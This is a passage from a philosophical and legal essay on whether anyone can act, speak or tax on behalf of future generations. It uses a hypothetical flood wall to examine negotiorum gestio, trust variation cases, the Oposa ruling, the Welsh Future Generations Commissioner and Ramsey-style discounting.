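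The council can never ask people who are not yet born, so the reason for making the neighbour wait does not apply to them. An economist might conclude that the council may build them skylights as well as walls. But the imaginary bargain is also harder to work out. If the council borrows the 1 million and leaves the residents of 2126 to repay it with interest, whether they would have accepted depends on an interest rate they had no chance to negotiate. At 3 per cent a year they would owe about 19 million, slightly less than the 20 million of damage the wall prevents. At 4 per cent they would owe about 50 million and would be better off with the flood.

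### The English refusal

English judges have mostly rejected negotiorum gestio. In *Falcke v Scottish Imperial Insurance Co* (1886), a man with an interest in a mortgaged life insurance policy paid a premium to keep the policy alive. The Court of Appeal refused to let him recover the money from the proceeds ahead of the mortgage lender. Lord Justice Bowen said that spending money to preserve another person's property does not by itself create a charge on the property or a duty to repay. "Liabilities are not to be forced upon people behind their backs," he said. The philosopher Robert Nozick later made a similar objection to charging people for benefits they had not requested.

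Under this rule, the neighbour gets his 2,000 back only if the owner chooses to pay him, but he is still responsible for any damage he does. English law therefore keeps something like the owner's rights under the Roman institution but drops most of the intervener's.

There are exceptions. A person who saves a ship at sea can claim a salvage reward, and a ship's master may take necessary steps to protect the cargo for its owners. A stranger who pays for a reasonable burial can recover the cost from the dead person's estate. Aitken's *Negotiorum Gestio and the Common Law* traces these rules to the Admiralty and church courts, whose judges had trained in Roman law, and concludes that the list of exceptions is closed. In the 1980s case *The Goring*, the Court of Appeal refused salvage to people who had rescued a boat on a river above the tidal limit, because Admiralty salvage did not extend that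 far.

Aitken's history explains well why the exceptions look so miscellaneous, but it is a weaker argument against adding to them, since judges could extend a good rule whatever court it came from. Lorenzen reports a wider principle in American law, under which someone who confers a benefit out of a sense of duty can recover payment if the recipient ought to pay for it.

Bowen's objection counts much more against the council's loan than against the wall. If the town pays for the wall without borrowing, it forces no debt on anyone in 2126, though it may still leave them with the repairs.

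### Judges who agree on behalf of the unborn

English law is more helpful when someone asks permission first. Suppose a grandfather leaves money in trust for his children during their lives and then for his grandchildren. If all the possible beneficiaries were adults, they could agree to divide the money differently. But a grandchild who might be born next year cannot agree, and his possible share can prevent the others from changing the division.

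In *Chapman v Chapman* (1954), the House of Lords held that judges had no general power to approve a change to a trust on behalf of an unborn beneficiary. Parliament gave them one in the Variation of Trusts Act 1958. A court may now agree to a change for children, adults who lack the capacity to decide, some people who may later become beneficiaries, and anyone unborn. Except with certain protective trusts, the change must benefit the person for whom the court agrees. Other adult beneficiaries must still consent for themselves. The court also expects a lawyer's written opinion on whether the change would benefit any children or unborn beneficiaries.

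Sometimes the benefit is a larger expected share. In *Goulding v James* (1997), a woman's will gave her daughter an income for life and left the capital to her grandson if he reached 40. If he died before then, his children would inherit. The daughter and grandson wanted to take 45 per cent each at once and put the remaining 10 per cent in trust for the grandson's children, who had not been born. An actuary valued those children's existing chance of inheriting at about 1.85 per cent of the estate. The Court of Appeal approved the plan, although it was clearly not what the dead woman had wanted.

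Judges also count benefits other than money. In *Re Weston's Settlements* (1969), a father wanted to move two family trusts to Jersey to save tax. Lord Denning refused because he thought the children might gain more from growing up in England than from the tax saved. In *Re Remnant's Settlement Trusts* (1970), a judge removed a clause that disinherited family members who became or married Roman Catholics. The Protestant side of the family lost a chance of extra money, but the judge thought freedom to marry and peace within the family were worth more to the children.

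This is the best-interests standard again. A judge decides what is good for someone he cannot meet, and his own values are likely to influence the answer. An unborn Protestant who cared about money and had no interest in marrying a Catholic might have preferred to keep the clause in *Remnant*.

Courts consider each unborn person's interests separately instead of adding up gains and losses across the group. In *Re Cohen's Settlement Trusts* (1965), a family proposed to divide a fund on a fixed date instead of waiting for a death. A grandchild born after the date but before the death would have lost everything. The judge refused to approve the change because it would not benefit that grandchild, even if it benefited most unborn grandchildren. Courts allow a risk that a reasonable adult would take for himself, but this grandchild would have had no prospect of gain.

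It would be hard for a council to pass this test. A flood wall may be good for most residents of 2126 and bad for one who would have earned her living from the marsh. The judge in a trust case can also compare an unborn grandchild's share before the change with her share after it. Those future residents have no share in the riverfront that anybody could value, and a town has no equivalent court to apply to. Even if it had one, the judge could approve the change only on behalf of the beneficiaries, and could not take 1 million from a pensioner who has no interest in the trust.

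Under article 1205 of the French Civil Code, two people can, without a judge, make a contract for the benefit of someone who does not yet exist, as long as she can be identified when performance is due. For instance, a council could pay a firm now to repair the house of whoever lives at a particular address after the next flood. That resident would have a right to the repair that she could enforce. Under article 1199, the contract could not require her to pay.

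### Suing for generations unborn

*Minors Oposa v Factoran* (1993) went further by letting living people sue on behalf of future ones. Filipino children, acting through their parents, sued the secretary of the environment for themselves and, they said, for generations not yet born. They asked for an order cancelling every timber licence in the Philippines and stopping new ones. According to their complaint, the country had 16 million hectares of rainforest 25 years earlier, and satellite images from 1987 showed only 1.2 million.

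The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Supreme Court reinstated it. The court held that the children could sue on behalf of later generations because each generation has a responsibility to the next to preserve the natural world. It also held that people could enforce the constitutional right to a balanced and healthful ecology.

The decision became famous, but the court only allowed the case to go to trial and did not cancel any licences. The legal scholar Dante Gatmaytan has argued that the decision does little to protect the environment. It is also weaker authority for representing the unborn than it first appears, because the children had their own interest in the forests and could probably have sued without mentioning anyone else.

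The Philippine courts later adopted a rule that lets any citizen sue under environmental laws "in representation of others, including minors or generations yet unborn". When someone files such a suit, the court must invite interested parties to come forward within fifteen days. This protects living people who disagree with the person claiming to represent them, but not people who haven't been born yet.

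Justice Marvic Leonen thought the courts had gone too far. *Resident Marine Mammals of the Protected Seascape Tañon Strait v. Angelo Reyes* (Leonen, 2015) concerned a challenge to oil exploration in which some petitioners sued in the name of whales and dolphins. Leonen agreed that the exploration contract was void, but he rejected what he called "feigned representation". He pointed out that the human petitioners could represent the animals only if the animals had chosen them and they knew the animals approved of the legal strategy.

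Leonen had a related objection to *Oposa*. A final judgment normally binds the people in whose name someone brought the case, so they cannot argue the same question again. If a stranger sues for future generations and loses, those generations may lose their claim before they are born. Leonen also worried that judges would oversimplify future people's interests, which nobody can determine, and would end up deciding political questions.

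Leonen would allow such a suit only if it had a clear legal basis and concerned an existing right, if the people represented could not have conflicting interests, and if a catastrophe was so imminent that immediate protection was necessary. He would have preferred to abandon the precedent altogether. But he accepted a claim by local fishers on behalf of themselves, their families and future generations, because exploration had already reduced their catches and the loss could continue for generations.

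His requirement that nobody's interests conflict is too strict. Among millions of people, someone would almost always gain from logging. That is also true of people alive now, and representatives still speak for them in court every day. The requirement of an imminent catastrophe would also exclude most work for people a century away. Refusing the suit doesn't necessarily leave the decision to them either, because if loggers cut down the last old forest, people in 2126 can't choose to keep it.

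Still, Leonen is right that a lost suit could bind future people. One solution would be to let them benefit from a successful suit without binding them to an unsuccessful one. This would resemble the asymmetry in negotiorum gestio, where the owner keeps her own claims even if the intervener makes mistakes. But a company could then win in one generation and face the same claim in the next.

### The neighbour's conditions applied to the wall

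To justify the flood wall on the same grounds as the neighbour would justify the roof, the council first has to show that it was managing someone else's affair. The riverbank belongs to the town today, although the flood damage will fall on the residents of 2126. The rule about Titius and Sempronius helps a little, since the council need not know who those residents will be. But Sempronius already existed and the affair was already his, while the council is looking after something that will only later become other people's affair.

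The council easily shows that it had no mandate from the residents. Its instructions from living voters do not defeat the argument because, as Lorenzen notes, an agent with a mandate from one person can also act unasked for another.

Usefulness is the condition least affected by the long delay. The law judges a repair from the time it began, so the man who propped up the building could recover his expenses even though it burned down. An engineer could therefore give evidence today that the wall was a sensible precaution, without knowing whether the flood will come. But she could not establish whether it was sensible from the residents' point of view, because they may be going to move uphill, in which case the council's wall would be like repairs to an abandoned house.

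Their presumed will is even harder to discover. The roof's owner has lived in her house for years, left her furniture there, and could have told the neighbour to leave the roof alone, so her silence is some evidence that she would want the repair. People who have not been born have had no chance to object, so their silence is not evidence of what they would want. They may also disagree with each other, and the Roman solution of protecting the partner who objected is not available, because a wall that destroys the marsh also destroys it for the residents who wanted to keep it.

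The council cannot meet the duty to notify the owner and wait for her answer. An emergency excuses the neighbour from this duty for a few weeks, until the owner comes home and takes over, but the council would need the excuse for a century. Under the French rule, it would also have to maintain the wall until the residents could take charge, perhaps twenty-five elections later. Today's councillors can set money aside for this, but they cannot promise that their successors will spend it properly. The residents might eventually ratify the work, which in French law is equivalent to a mandate, but only after the councillors have died.

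The council can take care, keep accounts and surrender its gains now. For example, a councillor who receives a commission from a cement company can pay it into the town's funds. But there is no owner with a reason to ask for it. When the roof's owner comes home, she may notice that the roofer charged for 400 tiles and laid 200, whereas the council's accounts may go unread unless some living person, such as a public commissioner, has the job of reading them.

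The neighbour gets his 2,000 back from the woman whose ceilings he saved, but the pensioner will have died before the residents of 2126 could repay her share of the 1 million. If the council borrows the money instead, the residents will have to repay it without any court having asked whether they wanted the wall. The council would then have a claim to repayment, which is the hardest claim for an intervener to establish in law. The residents could not demand damages and accounts as an ordinary owner can, because nobody would be left to sue.

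## Can anyone represent people who can neither choose nor dismiss them?

A commissioner whose job was to read the council's accounts might also go to the planning hearing, say she was there for the residents of 2126, and object that the wall is too low. Wales has employed an official of roughly this kind since 2016, Israel's parliament had one for five years, and the United Nations has discussed appointing one. Future people have no part in appointing such officials and cannot dismiss them, though it is natural to call the officials their representatives.

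### Permission before, answerability after

Political theorists usually require that people authorise their representative beforehand and be able to hold her to account afterwards. Hanna Pitkin, whose *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is still the usual starting point, objected that neither condition specifies what a representative should do in office. Neither is enough on its own, either. If authorisation were enough, a president elected for life would represent her voters however badly she treated them. If accountability were enough, a general who seized power would represent the country as soon as he promised an election.

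Ordinary elections let voters choose their representatives and dismiss them. A councillor who wins her seat in May has the voters' permission to act for them, and if she wastes their money they can remove her four years later. Some residents voted for her opponent, and the five-year-olds could not vote at all, but her opponent could have won, and the five-year-olds will be able to vote when they are older. The residents of 2126 will never be able to vote for or against this councillor.

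The philosopher Axel Gosseries has concluded that decisions affecting future people cannot be democratically legitimate, because those people cannot authorise them. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, replies that authorisation may not be necessary, since some claims to represent people can be democratically legitimate without it.

Everyday politics gives this reply some support. A charity may speak for refugees who have no vote and never chose its director, and few people think it should keep quiet until they have a say. But refugees can protest outside the charity's office or tell a journalist that the director misrepresents them. Perhaps their ability to object makes the charity's claim to speak for them respectable, and future people lack that ability too.

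### Representation as a claim

Michael Saward's theory starts from cases like the charity. In *The Representative Claim* (2010), he treats representation as something that people assert and others accept or reject, and elections as only one way of doing this. A maker presents a subject, usually a person or body, to an audience as standing for an object, a particular picture of a group. Saward calls the actual people behind the picture the referent. When a councillor tells a meeting that she stands for the town's hard-working families, she is both maker and subject. The hard-working families are the object, the residents in all their variety are the referent, and whoever is listening is the audience.

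Saward discusses the singer Bono, who said that he represented a lot of people in Africa who had no voice. Bono admitted that they hadn't asked him to and that it was cheeky, but he hoped they were glad. Saward treats this as a representative claim like any other, whose democratic legitimacy depends mainly on whether the people it concerns accept it when they are free to refuse. If a farmer in Ghana hears Bono on the radio and disowns him, that counts against the claim's legitimacy.

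A councillor who tells the planning hearing that the residents of 2126 demand a wall also has an audience, but none of those residents are in it. As with the unasked neighbour, their silence is not a sign of acceptance, and nobody can check her description of them against the real people.

The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales' *Future Generations Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) opens with a message from Ameerah, an imaginary ten-year-old living in 2050, who thanks people alive today for clean air and says they made her life better. The Commissioner, Derek Walker, then writes that he made each of his recommendations with her in mind. This may be a good way to get officials to think about 2050. But the office that claims to act for Ameerah also wrote her message, and it was unlikely to write one in which she complained.

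Living people could serve as a substitute audience. They can find out whether a speaker has read the flood maps and whether she owns shares in a cement company. They can also listen to an ecologist who says that the residents of 2126 would rather have the marsh, and comparing rival claims should expose some bad ones. But today's taxpayers have their own money at stake, and may find the ecologist persuasive because marshes are cheap. If they try to judge as future people would, they are relying on hypothetical acceptance again. Saward describes well what somebody does when she speaks for the unborn, but nobody can carry out the test that would make her claim legitimate.

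### Do present laws rule future people?

The lack of authorisation might not matter if the council doesn't rule the residents of 2126. Democratic theorists disagree about who is entitled to a say in a decision. Some would include everyone it affects, and others only the people who are subject to it (roughly, those who have to obey it). Gosseries (2021), in *Can We Rule the Future (and Does It Matter)?*, mentions a country that extends the life of a nuclear power station. This affects people in neighbouring countries, but it doesn't make them subject to the country's laws.

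If being affected by a decision is enough to give someone a say in it, future people clearly qualify. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, use this principle to include them in the demos, the people entitled to a democratic say, and so to justify giving them proxies. But the principle also gives nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision, since even a flood wall in one town may affect people in Peru over a century.

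If only subjection counts, we need to know whether a law can bind people after everyone who made it has died. Gosseries compares this with laws that apply abroad. France can criminalise what a French citizen does in another country, although its police cannot go there to arrest him. They can wait until he comes home or seize a house he owns in France. Neither method works across time. Today's police cannot reach a woman who breaks the council's by-law in 2126, and she cannot travel back to them. Some of her property may already exist, but the council can't confiscate it for an offence she has not yet committed. Because Gosseries takes ruling to consist of prescribing and enforcing, he concludes that people do not rule generations they will never meet, even though they leave them rules.

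He was responding to a challenge from Beckman, who had argued in 2013 that later people are free to change any law they inherit, and that if they keep it, they presumably want to. "Only the future can enforce the law on the future," Beckman wrote. According to Beckman, Gosseries holds in a later book that present decisions do govern future people. Beckman thinks this claim rests on the burdens those decisions impose, and he argues that imposing burdens is neither sufficient nor necessary for governing.

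Beckman seems right that burdening people is different from governing them. A town that builds a dam may halve the river's flow to people downstream without governing them, and a law against cannibalism governs many people who have never found it a burden. In his view, the more relevant condition is de facto authority, which a body has, roughly, when people generally treat its commands as binding. He thinks generations are unlikely ever to have it over one another.

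Other philosophers argue that the dead can rule through the institutions they leave behind. Suppose a company's head office in Chicago forbids staff to wear hats, and a shop manager in Leeds enforces the rule because she takes instructions from head office. Her staff are subject to people in Chicago whom they have never met. Similarly, if the council permanently bans building on the riverbank and a judge in 2126 fines a resident under the by-law, the council's command reaches the resident through the judge. For this to happen, the council must have meant to guide later people's conduct, and later officials must accept its rule as a reason to act and have the power to enforce it. The council's power over residents weakens as later councils amend the rules, and a revolution would end it.

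Gosseries could answer that the judge's own generation is the one ruling, since it could have repealed the by-law. But even living legislators depend on judges and police officers who could refuse to enforce their laws, and we still say that legislators rule. It is also misleading to treat the people of 2126 as one person who can change her mind. The resident may want the by-law repealed but be unable to assemble the two-thirds majority that the council of 2026 required.

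Unlike the ban, the wall doesn't command later residents to do anything, though it will limit what they can do with their river, as an old railway gauge limits later engineers. Most burdens that people worry about leaving to the future, such as a hotter climate, are more like the wall than the ban. Germany's Constitutional Court partly blurred the distinction in March 2021, when it considered a climate law that allowed such high emissions until 2030 that very deep cuts would have to follow. The court held that this affected later freedom in a way similar to an advance interference, and that the effect was legal as well as practical because the constitution requires climate action. However, the complainants were alive and could expect to face some of the cuts themselves.

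### Counting interests without speaking for anyone

Even if the council doesn't rule future residents, it may owe them a great deal. Gosseries points out that someone can take a narrow view of who is entitled to a democratic say and still accept demanding duties of justice towards everyone else. An engineer who includes 20 million of flood damage in her calculations takes the residents' interests into account without representing them, just as a farmer who brings his cows in from the rain looks after them without representing them.

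A representative speaks in the residents' name, and other people may count what she says as a vote. This can be useful, because if future damage appears only in a spreadsheet, the treasurer can delete it and nobody will object. But if she is wrong about the residents, she has attributed to them a view that isn't theirs, whereas an engineer who is wrong about the river hasn't misrepresented anyone.

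Beckman (2023), in *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power*, accepts that a democracy might include future people by giving them proxies. But he thinks full democratic legitimacy also requires that people have the power to create or amend the constitution, which the unborn lack. A proxy with three seats on the council would still work under rules that living people wrote, including the rule that gave her those seats. Beckman concludes that justice, rather than democratic legitimacy, should guide our concern for the long term.

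This conclusion seems right for most of what the council does. If the engineer is honest and competent, her figures give the residents much of what they could want from a planning meeting. But councils sometimes ignore honest engineers, especially in an election year, so there may still be a case for an official whose job is to make them harder to ignore.

### Trustees of the democratic process

Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, calls the underlying problem presentism, a bias in democratic laws in favour of people alive now. He traces part of it to the human preference for what is near. Democracy adds to it, because politicians are supposed to respond to the people who live under their laws, hold office for only a few years, and face an electorate with many older people. Thompson also sees some good in presentism, because a government that has to please living voters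 is less likely to sacrifice them for a glorious future.

Some theorists would reserve seats in parliament for representatives of the future. In one proposal, members of environmental groups would elect these representatives, which would give those members two votes and everyone else one. In another, every citizen would have a second vote to cast for a future-minded candidate. Thompson objects that nobody can say how many seats there should be, since the number of future people is no guide, and that the number proposed is usually arbitrary, such as two. He thinks it is a mistake to try to make these representatives look like ordinary ones, because they cannot have constituents in any normal sense.

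Thompson proposes that living people act as trustees of the democratic process. A traditional trustee judges what is good for the beneficiary. Thompson's trustee would make sure that later people can settle questions together, so she would not need to know whether the residents of 2126 will want a wall or a marsh. At a minimum, each generation would leave later ones as much capacity for collective decisions as it has. Thompson adapts this from Locke's rule that anyone who takes land must leave enough, and as good, for others. A stricter version would require each generation to give later people as much control as it can without reducing its own.

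The trustee doesn't need to predict in detail what people will want. She also avoids most of the non-identity problem, because she doesn't have to claim that any particular person will be better off. Her brief covers how people will decide rather than what they will decide, so she has fewer chances to pass off her own favourite policy as theirs.

Thompson proposes trustees for future citizens, modeled partly on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto laws on behalf of the common people. He suggests several powers for the trustees, though he calls them speculative. They could temporarily stop a measure that would seriously damage democracy later, and an independent court would then review their challenge. They could require governments to publish posterity impact statements justifying any harm to future citizens' ability to govern themselves. They could also make governments that did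 such harm anyway pay into a fund for repairing defects such as a bad voting system. The trustees could be a commission of experts or an assembly of citizens. Thompson thinks an assembly would have more legitimacy, and was impressed by one in British Columbia whose randomly chosen members spent months studying electoral systems.

He admits that future citizens could not hold any of these trustees to account, so he relies on the role to influence them. Someone whose job is to defend the future will probably come to care about it, partly because her colleagues expect her to. This is plausible, since defence lawyers often end up on their clients' side, but unlike future citizens, those clients can sack their lawyers.

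A more serious problem is that people need more than a good process. A town could inherit an excellent electoral system and still be under three metres of water. Thompson might answer, correctly, that a flooded town cannot govern itself well, but a trustee responsible for everything that affects self-government will soon be deciding about walls and marshes again. His principle gives much clearer guidance on the building ban. A trustee of the process should object to requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal it, even if she agrees that the riverbank is a bad place to build houses.

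### The Welsh Commissioner

Wales created a wider role than the one Thompson describes. In 2015 its parliament, now called the Senedd, passed an Act creating a Future Generations Commissioner to act as "a guardian of the ability of future generations to meet their needs". The role sounds rather like that of Thompson's trustees, but people's needs include food, energy and health as well as democracy.

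The First Minister, who leads the Welsh Government, appoints the Commissioner. Sophie Howe took up the post in 2016 and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. According to the annual report, the Act applies to 55 public bodies. Senedd Research's *The Well-being of Future Generations Act* lists bodies ranging from the Welsh ministers and local health boards to the National Library. Each must set wellbeing objectives and consider the long term in pursuing them.

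Much of the Commissioner's work is advice and persuasion. His strongest power, under section 20 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, is to review whether a body is safeguarding future generations' ability to meet their needs. He can require the body to provide information, unless another law prevents this, and make recommendations, which he must publish. Under section 22, in the part of the Act headed *The Future Generations Commissioner for Wales* (2023), the body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it is satisfied that there is good reason not to, or decides on an alternative. It must also publish its response.

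These exceptions leave the decision with the body. If the Commissioner told a council to raise its flood wall, the council could lawfully decide on sandbags instead. Welsh ministers, whom he also reviews, may issue guidance on how other bodies should respond to him, and those bodies must take it into account. But he can make a council explain itself in public, which may embarrass one that has no good explanation.

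Howe carried out two section 20 reviews as Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. The first, *Procuring well-being in Wales* (2021), examined how nine public bodies bought goods and services. The second, *Section 20 Review 2022*, examined the Welsh Government and drew on more than 40 sessions her office held with ministers, civil servants and others.

Walker announced his own review, Project Ynni (*ynni* is Welsh for energy), in July 2026. According to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026), it examines how ministers and public bodies can plan energy in ways that better serve current and future generations. After collecting views over the summer, he launched the formal review in November while visiting a school in South Wales. The review is too recent to show whether the power changes what public bodies do.

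In the week of the launch, he also urged ministers to stop approving new AI data centres until there was national guidance. Price reports in *Future Generations Commissioner calls for pause on all AI data centres* that the commissioner's office had commissioned a poll in which 66 per cent of people in Wales were concerned about the centres' effect on resources such as water and energy. The request may be sensible, but the poll is evidence of what living people think, and members of the Senedd already represent them.

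### The record after ten years

The office is pleased with its record. Walker writes in the annual report that the past year showed "this legislation works". In *A decade of safeguarding tomorrow*, a news feature for the tenth anniversary, Price credits him with helping to get more Welsh vegetables into school dinners and with making the government deal with pollution in all rivers, not just protected ones. Price also mentions a seaweed farm that used the Act to appeal successfully against a short-term licence. After a new government took office in May 2026, Walker (2026) wrote in *A Warning from the Future* that he welcomed seeing some of his recommendations reflected in its commitments.

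It is difficult to know how much of this the Commissioner caused. A party may adopt one of his proposals because he persuaded it or because it already liked the idea. In 2019 Mark Drakeford, then First Minister, cancelled a relief road for the M4 motorway that Howe had opposed. He cited its cost and its effect on the environment, and nobody can say whether he would have decided differently without her opposition. In 2026, before another announcement on the M4, the Commissioner warned against taking Wales backwards.

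A Senedd committee with members from four parties gave a much less favourable assessment in March 2026. According to Senedd's *Landmark Future Generations Act failing to deliver the change it promised* (2026), the committee found some good practice but thought implementation had been too slow. Few members of the public knew about the Act, public bodies still put short-term budget pressures first, and the Act lacked the power to hold them to account. The committee asked for a review in the first year of the new Senedd and changes before the 2030 election. Business News Wales' *People of Wales Must Help Shape Next Chapter of Future Generations Act* (2026) reports that Walker welcomed the committee's report.

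The committee's criticism deserves more weight than the office's praise of itself, because the committee had less reason to want a particular answer. But the committee was part of a parliament judging its own law, and it could establish only what public bodies had done, not whether people in 2126 will be better off.

Courts have added little pressure. The Caerphilly Observer quotes a commissioner as saying that very few people had tried to use the Act in judicial review, the procedure for challenging a public body's decision in court, and that none had obtained permission to proceed. The children in *Oposa* were allowed to proceed with their case.

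The Welsh Government (2026) published responses to 46 recommendations that the Commissioner, Walker, had made to it in *Future Generations 2025*. In the same report, he asked every public-sector organisation to commit by 2027 to a plan for becoming an accredited payer of the Real Living Wage, and asked public bodies to plan how to reduce health inequalities. Both measures would mainly help people alive now. Their children may benefit too, so this is not a misuse of the office, but the Commissioner is using some of his limited influence to help people who already have a vote.

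### Who gave the mandate, and who can take it back?

Israel gave its official more influence over new laws. In 2001 the Knesset, its parliament, created a Commission for Future Generations, with the retired judge Shlomo Shoham as commissioner. He could ask public bodies for information, give opinions on bills that would affect later generations, and ask for time to prepare those opinions, which in practice let him delay legislation. Members of the Knesset complained about the cost and about his interference in their work. When his term ended in 2006 nobody replaced him, and in 2010 the Knesset abolished the commission.

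Shoham's position was clearly precarious, because the politicians he was delaying could also abolish his job. But two offices in very different countries are not enough to show that an office for future people survives only if it is too weak to annoy anyone.

The United Nations seems never to have had an office representing future generations. Thompson notes that member states had always blocked formal proposals for a UN guardian of future generations. In 2021 the Secretary-General revived the idea by proposing a special envoy in his report *Our Common Agenda*. Member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations in September 2024, and Lawrence and Reder cite a United Nations University post from that October titled "Coming Soon A UN Envoy for Future Generations". But in 2026 Price still described the envoy as a UN proposal, and the Secretary-General does not appear to have appointed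 anyone. Writers who list the envoy among existing institutions have probably mistaken the proposal for an appointment.

Living people gave the Welsh and Israeli offices their mandates, and today's governments would give the UN envoy one too. That is enough for much of the work. The Senedd has the right to tell Welsh public bodies to think about 2126, and to pay someone to check whether they do. But future people never gave the Senedd a right to speak for them, so it cannot pass one on. Walker therefore has a mandate to demand documents from a health board, but Ameerah has not authorized him to say what she wants.

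The living can also take these mandates back. A First Minister will eventually choose Walker's successor, and the Senedd can amend or repeal the Act at any time. Politicians who think he defends future people too vigorously can weaken his office now, but people in 2126 cannot remove him if they think he neglected them.

The Senedd could try to protect the office by making it very hard to abolish, but that rule would also bind later generations. If people in 2126 thought the Commissioner was a waste of money, they might be unable to close an office that was set up for their benefit.

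## Who may be made to pay for benefits that come generations later?

Welsh taxpayers would hardly notice the cost of a commissioner, but a flood wall is expensive enough for the pensioner to ask why she has to pay for it. The council could avoid taxing her by borrowing the 1 million and leaving later residents to repay it, or by waiting for a rich resident to offer to pay. If it does tax her, it needs a reason that holds even if she votes against the wall.

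### A duty to save

Rawls gave the best-known argument that people owe savings to later generations as a matter of justice. Picchio (2024), in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth*, explains that Rawls's just savings principle sets the share of its output that a society should save at each level of wealth. Savings include schools and health care as well as machinery. A poor society should save a smaller share because saving hurts it more. Once a society has firmly established just institutions, the net saving required falls to zero, and people only have to maintain those institutions and the resources they depend on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls also thought that each generation should then leave at least the equivalent of what it received.

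Rawls derived this savings principle, like his others, by asking what people would choose if they did not know their place in society, including which generation they belonged to. If they care only about themselves, they have no reason to save, because their decision cannot change what their ancestors did. Rawls first dealt with this by assuming that they care about their descendants. He later dropped the assumption and asked them to choose the principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Someone who wants her ancestors to have saved must then accept the same savings schedule for herself.

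One objection to the method is that the first generation had no ancestors to save for it. Picchio thinks the method can answer this objection, but that people using the method would choose a principle requiring continual economic growth, which Rawls was trying to avoid.

If justice requires the pensioner to help pay for the wall, disagreeing does not excuse her, just as disliking courts does not excuse anyone from paying for them. Being poor does not excuse her either, because Rawls gave the saving needed for just institutions priority over raising the living standards of the worst-off people now. But his reason for asking less of poor societies is also a reason to tax her richer neighbours first.

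She has two better replies. First, in a prosperous country with secure institutions, 20 million in flood damage would not bring down the courts or stop elections, so the principle may not require the wall. Second, the principle concerns how much a society saves, not the form the savings take, so she could point to the school the town has just built. The council's best answer is that the town inherited a dry riverfront and, if it lets the riverfront flood, must leave later residents something equally good.

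### A duty to rescue

The philosopher Christopher Heath Wellman argued in 1996 that a state may coerce people because this is necessary to rescue others from the dangers of life without a state. Suppose a man is dying and the only way to get him to hospital is to take a stranger's car. Most people think you may take the car, even if its owner would refuse. She has a right to it, but that right can be overridden when someone else is in great danger and the burden on her is reasonable. Wellman thinks a state may override people's rights for the same reason, provided that each person bears only a fair share of the burden.

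He was writing about people who live at the same time, but his argument does not obviously depend on that. If the town has 10,000 taxpayers, the wall costs each of them 100, which is not much to prevent several people from drowning. It does not matter that the pensioner gains nothing or that she refuses. She could still object that the danger is small, that she cannot afford 100, or that the council does not need to force her to pay.

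The last objection is the hardest to answer. The man in the car will die today without help, but if the river will not become dangerous until 2100, a later council can build the wall and tax the people at risk. A duty to rescue justifies taxing the pensioner now only if waiting would make the rescue impossible or much more expensive, for example because a developer is about to build on the only suitable land. The duty also does not cover improvements such as the bandstand.

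### Being outvoted

Councils also tax people for things that nobody has a duty to provide, such as fountains. The usual justification is democratic. Residents disagree about how to spend their common funds, and a vote gives each an equal say. If the pensioner loses the vote, she has to pay, but she can still campaign against the wall and help elect a council that stops building it.

The council may build a wall on this ground even if justice does not require one. But if most residents vote against the wall, the council has no authority on this ground to build it, however many people would drown in 2126. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* quotes two economists who disagreed about whether a government should accept that result. Stephen Marglin thought that a democratic government should reflect only the preferences of its current citizens. These might include a wish to protect their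 grandchildren, but the grandchildren would not count separately. Arthur Pigou called the government "the trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens" and thought it had a duty to protect natural resources from people alive now.

Pigou seems right that citizens can vote for something unjust to future people. But a duty to those people rarely determines whether the council should spend 1 million or 3 million, or how much of it the pensioner should pay. An elected council has a better claim to settle these questions than an engineer who is sure of his figures.

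### What is 20 million worth a century early?

Before voting, the council has to compare 1 million now with 20 million in 2126. Economists usually do this by choosing an annual discount rate, *r*, and dividing the later sum by (1 + *r*)¹⁰⁰. Many of them calculate the rate from an equation named after Frank Ramsey:

*r* = δ + η*g*

Here δ (delta) is the rate of pure time preference, the percentage by which the same amount of wellbeing counts for less with each year of delay. Average consumption per person grows at rate *g*, and η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who is twice as rich, and if η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

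| δ | η | *g* | *r* | Value today of 20 million in 2126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | about 5 million |
| 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | about 95,000 |
| 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | about 1.3 million |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | about 360,000 |

The first row uses the values in the Stern Review, a report on climate change for the British government. With those values, the wall appears to be worth far more than it costs. With the values in the second row, the council would be wasting more than nine-tenths of its money. The second row is only an illustration, but its rate is close to those used by the economist William Nordhaus, one of Stern's main critics. A survey by Greaves puts his 2008 rate at 5 per cent, and one by the economist Traeger puts it at 5.5. The wall is worth building at any rate below about 3 per cent.

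In the last row, the council would reject the wall even though it gives future wellbeing almost the same weight as present wellbeing. It would do so because it expects the people behind the wall to be rich. At 2 per cent growth, the residents of 2126 will be about seven times as rich as people are now, and with η at 2, an extra pound will do them only about a fiftieth as much good.

Growth is a very uncertain forecast, whereas the choice of δ is mostly an ethical judgement. Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent to allow for the chance that humanity dies out, and otherwise counted all generations equally. The main argument for counting them equally is impartiality, since curing someone's headache seems to do the same good in 2126 as today. Greaves adds the case of Sarah, who could live in this century or the next. If she would be slightly better off in the next century and nobody else would be affected,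 then with a positive δ her living later could still count as the worse outcome.

On the other side, the economist Kenneth Arrow calculated that under some plausible assumptions a zero δ would require people to save more than two-thirds of their income. Philosophers including Parfit have replied that future wellbeing can be just as valuable as ours even if we have no duty to maximise the total. This reply seems right. If a tax is too heavy for the pensioner, the council should limit the tax, and it can do so without treating a drowning in 2126 as less important than one today.

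The value of η is partly a matter of fact, since people might measure how much good extra money does for the rich. But economists also use η to express how much they dislike inequality between generations, which is an ethical judgement. Adding up everyone's wellbeing is also an ethical judgement. Greaves points out that the method sets aside the question of whether future people have rights that we may not violate, even for a greater total good.

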